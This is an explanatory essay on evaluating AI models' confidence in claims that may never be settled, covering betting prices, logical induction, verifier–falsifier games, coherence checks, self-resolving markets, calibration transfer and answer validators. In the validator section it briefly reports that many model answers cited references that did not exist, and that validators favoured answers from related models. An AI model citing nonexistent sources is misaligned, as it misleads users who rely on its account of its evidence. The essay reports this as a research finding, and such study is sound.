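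### Working back from prices to credence

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in p and a 50% chance of ever finding out the answer, regardless of whether p is true. A bet that pays $1 if p is found to be true, and nothing otherwise, has a fair price of 0.6 × 0.5 = $0.30. The same bet on not-p has a fair price of 0.4 × 0.5 = $0.20. The two prices add up to $0.50, which matches the 50% chance of finding out. Dividing 0.30 by 0.50 gives back the credence of 0.6.

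The division works only because the chance of finding out is the same whether the claim is true or false. For B the two chances may differ, because file tests can show that B is true but not that it is false. The next table keeps the credence at 0.6 and changes only the chances of finding out.

| Chance of finding out if p is true | Chance if p is false | Price of p | Price of not-p | Price of p as a share of both |
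|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $0.30 | $0.20 | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | $0.30 | $0.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | $0.15 | $0.30 | 33% |

Someone who sees only the two prices can't recover the credence, because there are three unknown quantities and only two prices.

The last column also gives the fair price of a ticket if the seller refunds the buyer whenever the question remains open. This price measures the credence in p conditional on the question being settled. Evaluators who annul unsettled questions, or leave them out of a Brier score, are in effect offering this refund. A model with a credence of 0.6 in B would then get its best expected score by reporting 100%, because file tests can only settle B as true. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule when every claim gets a result, but here it would reward the model for overstating its credence. An evaluator could avoid this by asking about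 a claim that will be settled as either true or false, such as "At least one of the next 1,000 files will make it crash".

### Separating credence from the price of a bet

A defender of classical probability can accept all these prices and still say that credences in p and not-p must add up to 1. The person in the table always has a credence of 0.6 in p, but the value of a ticket changes because it depends on the chance of collecting as well as the chance of being right.

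De Finetti's writings give some support to this reply, though he refused to apply probability to claims that nobody could check. According to Berkovitz, he treated bets as a way to measure degrees of belief rather than as their definition. He worried that bettors might hide their opinions or care about money in ways that distort their choices. These worries make sense only if bettors already have opinions for the bets to measure.

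The market price of a bet, even one that will pay out, may differ from its value to someone who keeps it. Weatherson says in a footnote that his numbers give at best the value of holding a bet, and that people trade on its exchange value. A trader may pay 40 cents for a ticket on F that will probably never pay out, hoping to sell it for 50.

If bets don't force credences to add up to 1, the rule that they should needs another justification. The philosopher James Joyce offers one based on accuracy. Suppose someone gives 0.3 to p and 0.2 to not-p. If p is true, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04, a total of 0.53. If p is false, the total is 0.73. Raising the two credences to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total to 0.405 if p is true and 0.605 if p is false. The credences that add up to 1 are therefore more accurate either way, even if nobody ever learns whether p is true.

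The arithmetic is sound, but an intuitionist would not grant that p must be true or false when nobody can find out which. Berkovitz objects to the idea of accuracy behind the argument. If a coin is known to land heads 30% of the time, the best credence in heads is 0.3. But if the coin lands heads, a credence of 1 is closer to the truth. Berkovitz concludes that Joyce is really describing a degree of expectation, which is de Finetti's notion, and that closeness to the truth plays no part in choosing it. The argument from accuracy also rules out only incoherent sets of credences, so it can't show that a credence of 0.6 in F is better than one of 0.4.

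An evaluator can still compare a model's credence in F with its other credences. If a better program overtakes this one by 2030, then F is true on the one-day reading, so a model that gives 60% to F cannot consistently give 70% to the dated claim. Coherence tests on models use the same kind of comparison. The dated claim will eventually be settled, and so will similar claims about other programs. A poor record on these would be a reason to distrust the 60%, although it would not settle F.

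### A market in logical sentences

Mathematicians face a version of this problem when they estimate how likely a conjecture is, but the classical laws of probability don't allow them any doubt. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If this is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" entails it. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that entails it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't meet that standard.

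Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard, now often called Garrabrant induction. Every sentence in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the share's price. Each day a theorem prover may add to the list of proved sentences. The traders are computer programs whose strategies must be reasonably fast to compute. A reasoner meets the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the standard. For example, if no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

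Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain how the system values shares without waiting for a proof. It values a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the theorem prover has proved so far. One share in p and one in not-p are together worth $1 under every such assignment, even if nobody ever proves either sentence. A trader who could keep buying the pair for 50 cents would become rich without limit on paper, so in the long run the two prices must add up to $1. Weatherson's bettors would value the same pair at the chance of finding out which sentence is true. The two theories disagree because Garrabrant and colleagues count wealth that a trader may never be able to spend.

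"Logical Induction" proves that each price approaches a limit. If a price kept rising and falling by a substantial amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits obey the classical laws of probability. A limit is 1 only if the axioms prove the sentence and 0 only if they refute it, so a sentence they neither prove nor refute has a limit strictly between 0 and 1, although the theorem doesn't determine the value.

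Suppose version 3.2 always either opens a file or crashes, and the axioms neither prove nor refute the formal version of C. Then no file makes the program crash, because a step-by-step record of that run would refute C. So C is true, but its price would stay below $1 even with unlimited time to think.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, and most of its guarantees concern the distant future. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, add that it doesn't use the connection between "File 17 makes it crash" and "Some file makes it crash". It also assumes a set of axioms without justifying them, and it doesn't readily extend to claims outside formal logic.

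### Why markets tend to price proof

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want a market that can also handle claims about the world. For a claim like B, an ordinary ticket works, because it pays $1 when a crash occurs. For a claim like C, they suggest a ticket that pays $1 at once, which the holder must return if a crash occurs. Their examples are "Bob will die" and "Bob is immortal".

These two contracts remove Harman's discount. Someone who holds both the B and C tickets receives $1 immediately. If a crash occurs, the holder returns that dollar and collects another on B. The pair is always worth $1, so the two prices should add up to $1 even if nobody can ever establish C. This works only if the holder can repay the dollar, perhaps decades later.

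Neither contract works for a some-all claim, such as "After some release, no later release will crash", because no finite amount of testing can verify or refute it. A market on such a claim usually pays out when someone proves it. A trader who is 95% sure that a conjecture is true, but sees only a 10% chance of a proof before the deadline, should pay about 10 cents for the ticket. An evaluator who read that price as the probability that the conjecture is true would badly underestimate the trader's confidence.

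Settling a limited version of the claim each day, and extending the limit as time passes, can fail. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the claim that some whole number x is at least as large as every whole number y. The claim is false, since there is no largest whole number. But if x and y may only go up to 10, x = 10 meets the condition x ≥ y, and if they may go up to a million, x = 1,000,000 does. The claim looks true under every finite limit. The claim about releases has the same problem, because among the first 50 releases there is always one after which none of the 50 crashes, namely the fiftieth, even if crashes continue forever.

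They also prove that no other formula would solve the problem in general. Their lemma concerns the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which gives log(p) for a true claim to which the forecaster gave probability p and log(1 − p) for a false one. No computer procedure can calculate a score for each claim on each day that always approaches the right value, if the claims include every sentence on the fourth level of the ladder of quantifiers. The statement that a score approaches a given value is only on the third level. If such a procedure existed, that statement would define truth for the fourth-level sentences, which no third-level statement can do. The same proof rules out a ticket whose value always approaches $1 for true claims and zero for false ones.

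For claims about endless test results, such a ticket is already impossible on the second level. If one existed, a tester could believe the some-all claim whenever the ticket was worth more than 50 cents and its negation whenever it was worth less, and would eventually be right for good whether the claim was true or false. But the negation is an all-some claim, which no method can verify in the limit.

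### Playing for a claim

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replace the missing answer with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier tries to show that the claim is true, and a Falsifier that it is false. When the claim begins with "some", the Verifier chooses a finite set of cases, and the claim now has to hold for at least one of them. When it begins with "all", the Falsifier chooses the set, and the claim has to hold for every case in it. The players continue until they reach a claim that someone can check. If this last claim is true, the Verifier wins $1; otherwise the Falsifier does.

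Take the claim "After some release, every later release will open all 4,000 files in the publisher's test collection without crashing", and suppose that the publisher never stops issuing releases. A game might go like this:

1. The Verifier chooses release 20. The claim is now "Every release after 20 will pass".
2. The Falsifier chooses releases 21 to 60. The claim is now "Releases 21 to 60 will all pass".
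3. Once release 60 is out, a tester opens the files with all 40 releases. The Verifier wins if none of them crashes.

If release 25 is the last that ever crashes, the original claim is true, but this Verifier loses and would have won by choosing release 25 or any later one. If every tenth release crashes, without end, the claim is false, and the Falsifier can win by choosing any ten releases in a row after the Verifier's choice. Hintikka's players choose one case at a time, so his Falsifier would have to pick a single release that crashes.

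A ticket on the claim is the right to play as the Verifier, and its price depends on the players as well as on whether the claim is true. Suppose a trader has a credence of 0.7 in the claim and expects the Verifier to win 90% of games if it is true and 10% if it is false. The ticket is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = $0.66. With a worse Verifier, the price would fall even though the trader's credence stayed the same. The Verifier can also improve its odds by choosing release 1,000,000, but then the game may not end within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

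Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's theorem is not that prices always approach the truth, but that the price approaches $1 if some computer program can play the Verifier's part and beat every program that plays the Falsifier's. If the price didn't approach $1 in that case, they argue, a trader could keep buying cheap tickets and winning. But their rules let a player pass with no deadline while working out a move, and the proof doesn't deal with a Falsifier who passes forever. If the claim is true and the Verifier has chosen release 25, such a Falsifier never loses, so the Verifier never collects.

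Without a rule against endless passing, the theorem appears to imply something impossible. If a claim of the form "there is some number x such that, for all numbers y, ..." is true, a program that names the right x wins as the Verifier. If the claim is false, a program that searches for a counterexample y wins as the Falsifier. Prices would then approach the right answer for every such claim, which no computable method can achieve. A deadline for moves would stop the endless passing, but the Falsifier might then have to move before finding the counterexample.

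A price of 60 cents in this market therefore means that traders expect the Verifier to win about six games in ten against the available opponents, not that the claim is 60% likely to be true. The prices also cannot, in general, obey all the classical laws of probability. Under those laws, the probability of "Some release will crash" is the limit of the probabilities of a crash among the first ten releases, the first hundred and so on. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use their lemma to show that the market's limiting prices cannot always follow this rule.

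The game also needs a claim with clear cases to choose from, which E doesn't provide as it stands. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest treating some claims of this sort as summaries of other claims that people can check. "Bob committed the crime" may never be settled directly, but if it is true, it is more likely that evidence against him will turn up, or that office supplies will go missing if someone hires him. Similarly, E could stand for whatever makes low crash counts, short repair times and few complaints tend to occur together in programs written in one language. They leave open how a market would choose summaries and settle bets on them.

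## Assessing confidence when no answer will arrive

An evaluator judging a model's 60% confidence in F can seldom consult a market in F, but can usually look at the model's record on other claims, ask it related questions, or compare it with other models. Six methods use this kind of evidence. Each relies on an assumption that can't be tested on F, because F is unsettled.

### Extending the record from settled claims

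Suppose a model states 1,000 claims at 90% confidence. An evaluator settles 400 of them and finds 360 true, which is exactly 90%. Depending on the other 600, the model was right about anywhere from 36% to 96% of its claims. In general, if the evaluator settles a share s of the claims, and a share a of those are true, the model's accuracy on all its claims lies between

s × a and s × a + (1 − s)

The range is 1 − s wide, so its width depends only on the share of claims the evaluator settles. The Brier score is 0.09 on the settled claims, but it could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.52 on all 1,000.

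To report a single figure, an evaluator has to assume that unsettled claims are true as often as settled ones. This is reasonable if whether a claim was settled has nothing to do with whether it is true. An evaluator can ensure this by drawing claims at random and pursuing each one until it is settled. More often, evaluators settle the claims that are easiest to look up, and the model has probably seen those answers in training.

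Sorting the claims by subject makes the assumption weaker and easier to defend. Suppose 300 of the settled claims are about release dates, with 285 true, and 100 are about crashes, with 75 true. Another 100 claims about dates and 500 about crashes are unsettled. If the unsettled claims on each subject are true as often as the settled ones, 95 of those about dates and 375 of those about crashes are true. The model's accuracy across all 1,000 claims is then 83%, compared with 90% on the settled claims alone.

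Even within one subject, whether anybody learns the outcome can depend on what it is. Testing can settle B only as true and C only as false, so a record of "some" claims settled by testing will look perfect. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from the courts. If a suspect goes to jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. The predictions that can be checked are about people a judge thought safe to release, so they are weak evidence about everyone else.

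A second, more thorough search can test the assumption. Suppose the evaluator draws 60 of the 600 unsettled claims at random and has an expert spend a day on each. The expert settles 50, of which 35 are true. The other ten could all be false or all be true, so between 35 and 45 of the 60 are true. This suggests that 350 to 450 of the 600 are true and that overall accuracy is 71% to 81%. Sampling error widens the accuracy range to roughly 63% to 87%. The model now looks overconfident, although it was perfectly calibrated on the first 400 claims.

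An expert who spends a day on F still can't settle it. If many of the 600 claims are like F, most of the 60 will remain unsettled, and the range will hardly narrow.

### Scoring a claim's consequences

An evaluator may be able to test a prediction that follows from a claim even when nobody can settle the claim itself. Take E on its causal reading, that the language itself makes programs more reliable. If this is true, programs in that language will probably crash less often next year than programs in another. The evaluator asks the model how likely that difference in crashes is, waits a year and calculates a Brier score.

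The score measures how well the model predicts crashes. It is evidence about the model's confidence in E only if E's rivals predict something different, and they may not. Perhaps the language does nothing and careful programmers happen to prefer it. Suppose model X gives 80% to the language, 10% to the programmers and 10% to neither explanation, while model Y gives 10% to the language, 80% to the programmers and 10% to neither. Both models think that either explanation makes fewer crashes 95% likely, and that without one the chance is 50%. Each then forecasts fewer crashes with probability

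0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

X and Y get the same score whatever happens, although one is eight times as confident in E as the other. Repeating the comparison every year would not distinguish them.

An experiment might distinguish the rival claims. If a company assigns its programmers to the two languages at random, differences in how careful they are no longer favour either language. Suppose both models now put the probability of fewer crashes with the first language at 0.95 if that language helps and 0.5 if it doesn't. X's forecast is then 0.86 and Y's is 0.545. If the first language does have fewer crashes, their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.21. The evaluator should therefore look for predictions on which the rival claims differ. Sometimes no such prediction is practical to test, as with C and "One file in a billion makes it crash".

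The evaluator should not let the model choose the predictions alone. A model asked what follows from E might answer "People will still be writing programs in this language next year", which is nearly certain and has no bearing on reliability. One safeguard is to ask for each prediction's probability twice, once supposing the claim is true and once supposing it is false. If the two answers are the same, the prediction can't test the claim.

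A prediction can also fail for reasons unconnected with the claim. If the first language's list fills up with games, which crash more than text editors, that language may do worse next year even though it helps prevent crashes. The evaluator needs to write down assumptions, such as that the mix of programs will stay the same, along with the prediction.

### Testing coherence

A model that gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.45 to its negation has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 1. We can detect the mistake without settling the claim, but we can't tell which number is wrong. Bettors who may never learn the answer can reasonably price a claim and its negation at less than $1 in total, but they should not price them at more than $1.

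In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using 380 questions about the future and four checks. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Forecasts of a running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, should not be lower for later years. The probabilities of two events, A and B, should obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

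GPT-4's violations exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 11% of the negations and 59% of the questions on Bayes' rule. When the researchers told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together, the figure for negations fell to 3%, but the model did no better on rewording or on Bayes' rule. These models are now old, but the experiment is still a reason not to infer general coherence from one check, especially one that a developer has worked on.

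Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks and measured every violation on the same scale. They treat the model's probabilities as prices that a trader can move. Moving the price of a claim from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false, and a negative result is a loss. The violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome. If a claim has probability p and its negation has probability q, this is

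−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45, the trader moves the prices to about 0.63 and 0.37 and makes a guaranteed profit of 0.024. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give roughly that much. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but give a profit of 0.057.

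The researchers ran these checks on eight models, some with and some without step-by-step reasoning. One set of questions came from forecasting websites and the other from news articles. All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores. The table gives the correlation between each model's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means less coherent models forecast worse. The last column shows the result of applying each condition to a model that answers 0.5 to every question.

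| Check | Condition | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Does constant 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If X implies Y, P(X) ≤ P(Y) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
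| Or | P(X or Y) is at least the larger of P(X) and P(Y), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × P(not Y) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

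A model that always outputs a probability of 0.5 has no violation on the negation check and passes six others. It fails the two checks on conditional probabilities, which had the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. An evaluator with time for only a few checks should probably start with those two.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because stronger models tend to do better at everything and Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Violations averaged over all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure of violation, based on standard deviations, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

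Making a model more coherent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts by trading related answers against each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find both the correlation and its limits. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events involving each stock's next-day return, such as a return above a certain level. They measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, which equals the smallest adjustment that would make all the probabilities coherent. If a model gives 0.70 for an event and 0.45 for its opposite, the measure is 0.075, because lowering both by that amount makes them add up to 1.

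Average profits ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, a factor of about 100, while Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. But some models may have seen the stock prices in training, which would affect their Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

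How coherent a model appears depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single request, the incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks increased it, including a user's mention that their phone battery was at 70%. An evaluator who wants to know how coherent a model is for ordinary users should therefore ask each question in a separate conversation.

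The same model's average profit was 0.002 for the next day's returns and 0.007 to 0.008 for single days two, five and ten years ahead. The researchers could calculate these figures without waiting for the returns. Paleka and colleagues likewise published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. An evaluator can run the same checks on a claim that will never resolve, but nobody can then find out whether the link with accuracy holds.

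Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) show in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that forecasts can become more coherent but less accurate. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1 on questions released between May and July 2026. A language model without special training removed all measured coherence violations by reconciling related forecasts, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A model they trained to compare the reasoning behind the forecasts left some violations but improved the score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 3%.

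A perfect coherence score is therefore compatible with worse forecasts. It will also mean less if developers train models to achieve it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes such training, with a penalty for incoherent probabilities.

### Comparing with better-informed judges

Another approach is to ask several forecasters about the same claim and score each against the others. The simplest rule rewards forecasters for agreeing, but this penalizes anyone with unusual information. Suppose the claim is that a program is reliable, and everybody knows that 90% of similar programs are. One forecaster has also seen a private crash report that lowers its estimate to 60%. The others, who haven't seen the report, will say 90%, so this forecaster scores higher by saying 90% too.

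Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to remove this temptation. In an early version, from 2005, the organiser uses each forecaster's report to predict a peer's report, and pays the forecaster according to the prediction's accuracy. If a crash report makes it more likely that the peer has seen one too, disclosing it improves the prediction. These rules make honesty a good policy when the others are honest, but many also reward forecasters who all give the same answer without looking at any evidence.

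Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on a related idea. It runs as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average.
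3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. The market pays everyone else according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one.

If a forecaster changes the probability from "old" to "new" and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r × ln(new/old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 receives 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.26 if it is 0.3. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters can't profit by all saying the same thing.

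If the last forecaster knew the truth, r would be 1 or 0 and this would be an ordinary logarithmic score. The final forecast can replace the truth because of the information it reflects. Suppose a forecaster's honest credence is 0.7. It expects later forecasters to learn more, and thinks the final forecast has a two-thirds chance of being 0.95 and a one-third chance of being 0.2. These average to 0.7, its current credence, because a forecaster that expected better information to raise its credence on average should already have raised it. The payment is linear in r, so only the average of r affects what the forecaster expects to earn. Its best report is therefore 0.7, as it would be if the market waited for the truth.

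The argument fails if a forecaster can mislead the person who sets r. The market therefore pays the last few forecasters a flat fee, so that everyone whose payment depends on r reports several steps before the final forecast. The independent information that arrives in between reduces the effect of a false report. Because the market closes at a random time, no forecaster can be sure of being among the last few, so each has a reason to take care.

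Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational, start from the same prior probabilities, and have information that is independent given whether the claim is true. Experiments with similar earlier payment rules have had mixed results.

Language models are likely to break the independence assumption, because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose three models each assert the same claim based on evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, three independent pieces of such evidence give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. But if all three models learned the claim from the same blog post, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

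A final forecaster who counts the post three times will forecast 98%. Someone who knows about the common source and honestly moves the forecast from 50% to 80% then receives 0.44, but would have received 0.60 for moving it to 98%. The market therefore rewards sharing the mistake more than noticing it. Adding models makes this worse, since ten models that read the same post look like overwhelming evidence. An evaluator should at least use models from different developers and ask where each got its information, although even unrelated developers train on many of the same web pages.

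### Borrowing calibration from another model

A model that answers poorly can still be well calibrated, and an evaluator may be able to use it to correct a model that answers better. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with forecasts of whether an investment will double in value. The primary model, which the evaluator wants to correct, forecasts 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half. The reference model, which the evaluator trusts to be calibrated, always forecasts 50%.

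The primary model's forecasts average 40%. If the reference is calibrated, 50% of the investments will double, so the primary model can't be calibrated too. Kong and colleagues make the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here means raising the forecasts to 20% and 80%. Let a and b be the true rates in the two halves. The expected Brier score falls by

½[(a − 0.1)² − (a − 0.2)²] + ½[(b − 0.7)² − (b − 0.8)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09

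Since a and b average 0.5, they add up to 1, so the evaluator can know without any answers that the improvement is 0.01 whatever the individual rates are. But if the primary model had assigned 30% and 70%, the two models would not have contradicted each other. The method would then have changed nothing, even if the true rate was 50% in both halves and the primary model was badly miscalibrated.

Kong and colleagues tried the method on three families of small language models. In each family, the primary model was the chatbot, and the reference was the base model it was trained from. They used multiple-choice exams with known answers, but did not use the answers to make the correction. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on two of the exams.

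| Family and exam | Reference | Primary, before | Primary, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

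The error fell in every case, but much more for some models than others. About half of LLaMA's error remained, although its references were the best calibrated on both exams. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the LLaMA base model's many low-confidence answers, which left less information to transfer. The correction worked well for Ministral on CommonsenseQA with a reference whose own error was 0.135. A reference's calibration is therefore not enough to predict how well the correction will work.

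There is also no way to confirm a reference model's calibration on claims that never get settled. Kong and colleagues suggest comparing the two models on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but relying on the result for unsettled claims again assumes that they resemble settled ones.

### Screening answers to unsolved questions

A validator is a model that judges answers without having the correct ones. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used validators on 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They filtered about 3 million questions by age, popularity and model ratings, then had people review the remaining ones. Many of the 500 are about mathematics, and others ask for things like the title of a half-remembered novel.

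In the main validator, a model first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each stage three times, and one negative verdict rejects the answer. People then check the answers that pass.

OpenAI's o3-pro had the highest pass rate, with passing answers to 75 of the 500 questions (15%). GPT-4o had none. At least one model gave a passing answer to 144 of the questions. By 22 September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed 10. Many of the others cited references that did not exist.

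A pass rate is a poor substitute for accuracy. Of the 91 questions checked, 10 (11%) had a confirmed correct answer, but the people checking found it easier to show that an answer was wrong than that it was right, so the 53 unchecked questions may have a larger share of correct answers. Without assumptions about those 53, between 10 and 63 of the 144 questions (7% to 44%) have a correct answer among those that passed. For o3-pro, people had checked 46 of the 75 answers that passed and confirmed four. Its accuracy on all 500 questions could be as low as 0.8%, if those four are the only correct answers, or as high as 92%, if every answer that people didn't check is correct, including those the validator rejected. The upper figure is implausible, but the assumption that the validator seldom rejects correct answers needs its own evidence.

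Nie and colleagues looked for such evidence in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Their most precise validator combined two models. Only 40% of the answers it passed were correct, and it rejected three quarters of all correct answers. These and the other published figures imply that it passed 24 of 435 wrong answers, or 5.5%.

Error rates like these can't be used to correct the pass rates on the unsolved questions, because they evidently differ between the two sets of questions. If a validator passed 5.5% of wrong answers to the unsolved questions and a larger share of correct ones, every model should have a pass rate of at least about 5.5%, even if it got nothing right. Six of the eight models tested on those questions were below that.

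Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model or from others by the same developer, another sign that related models share errors. The three-stage version largely removed this bias on the exam. But rankings were unstable, and four of the five models that Nie and colleagues compared came first under at least one validator. They conclude that rankings should not rely on validators alone, and invite experts to review the answers on a public website.

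### What to report for an unsettled claim

Instead of one accuracy figure, the evaluator can report a range, the method that produced it and the assumption it depends on. For the 1,000 claims at 90%, the report might read:

*The evaluator settled 400 claims, of which 360 were true. With no assumption about the rest, between 36% and 96% of all 1,000 are true. An expert searched further on a random 60 of the 600 unsettled claims. Assuming that the expert's verdicts are correct, and allowing for chance and for the ten claims the expert could not settle, the share is roughly 63% to 87%.*

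A report on a single claim needs different evidence. Suppose the model gives 60% to F, on the reading that some day a program with a higher score will have more users, and 45% to its negation. The evaluator also has 80 settled claims about whether one program would overtake another by a stated date, all of which the model put at between 55% and 60%. Of these, 36 came true, or 45%. The report might then read:

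*F is unsettled, and observation could only ever show it to be true. The model's confidence in F is 55% to 60%, depending on whether the question is about F or its negation. Similar claims with deadlines came true 34% to 56% of the time, allowing for chance. This suggests that 55% to 60% is too high for F only if the model overrates claims without a deadline in the same way.*
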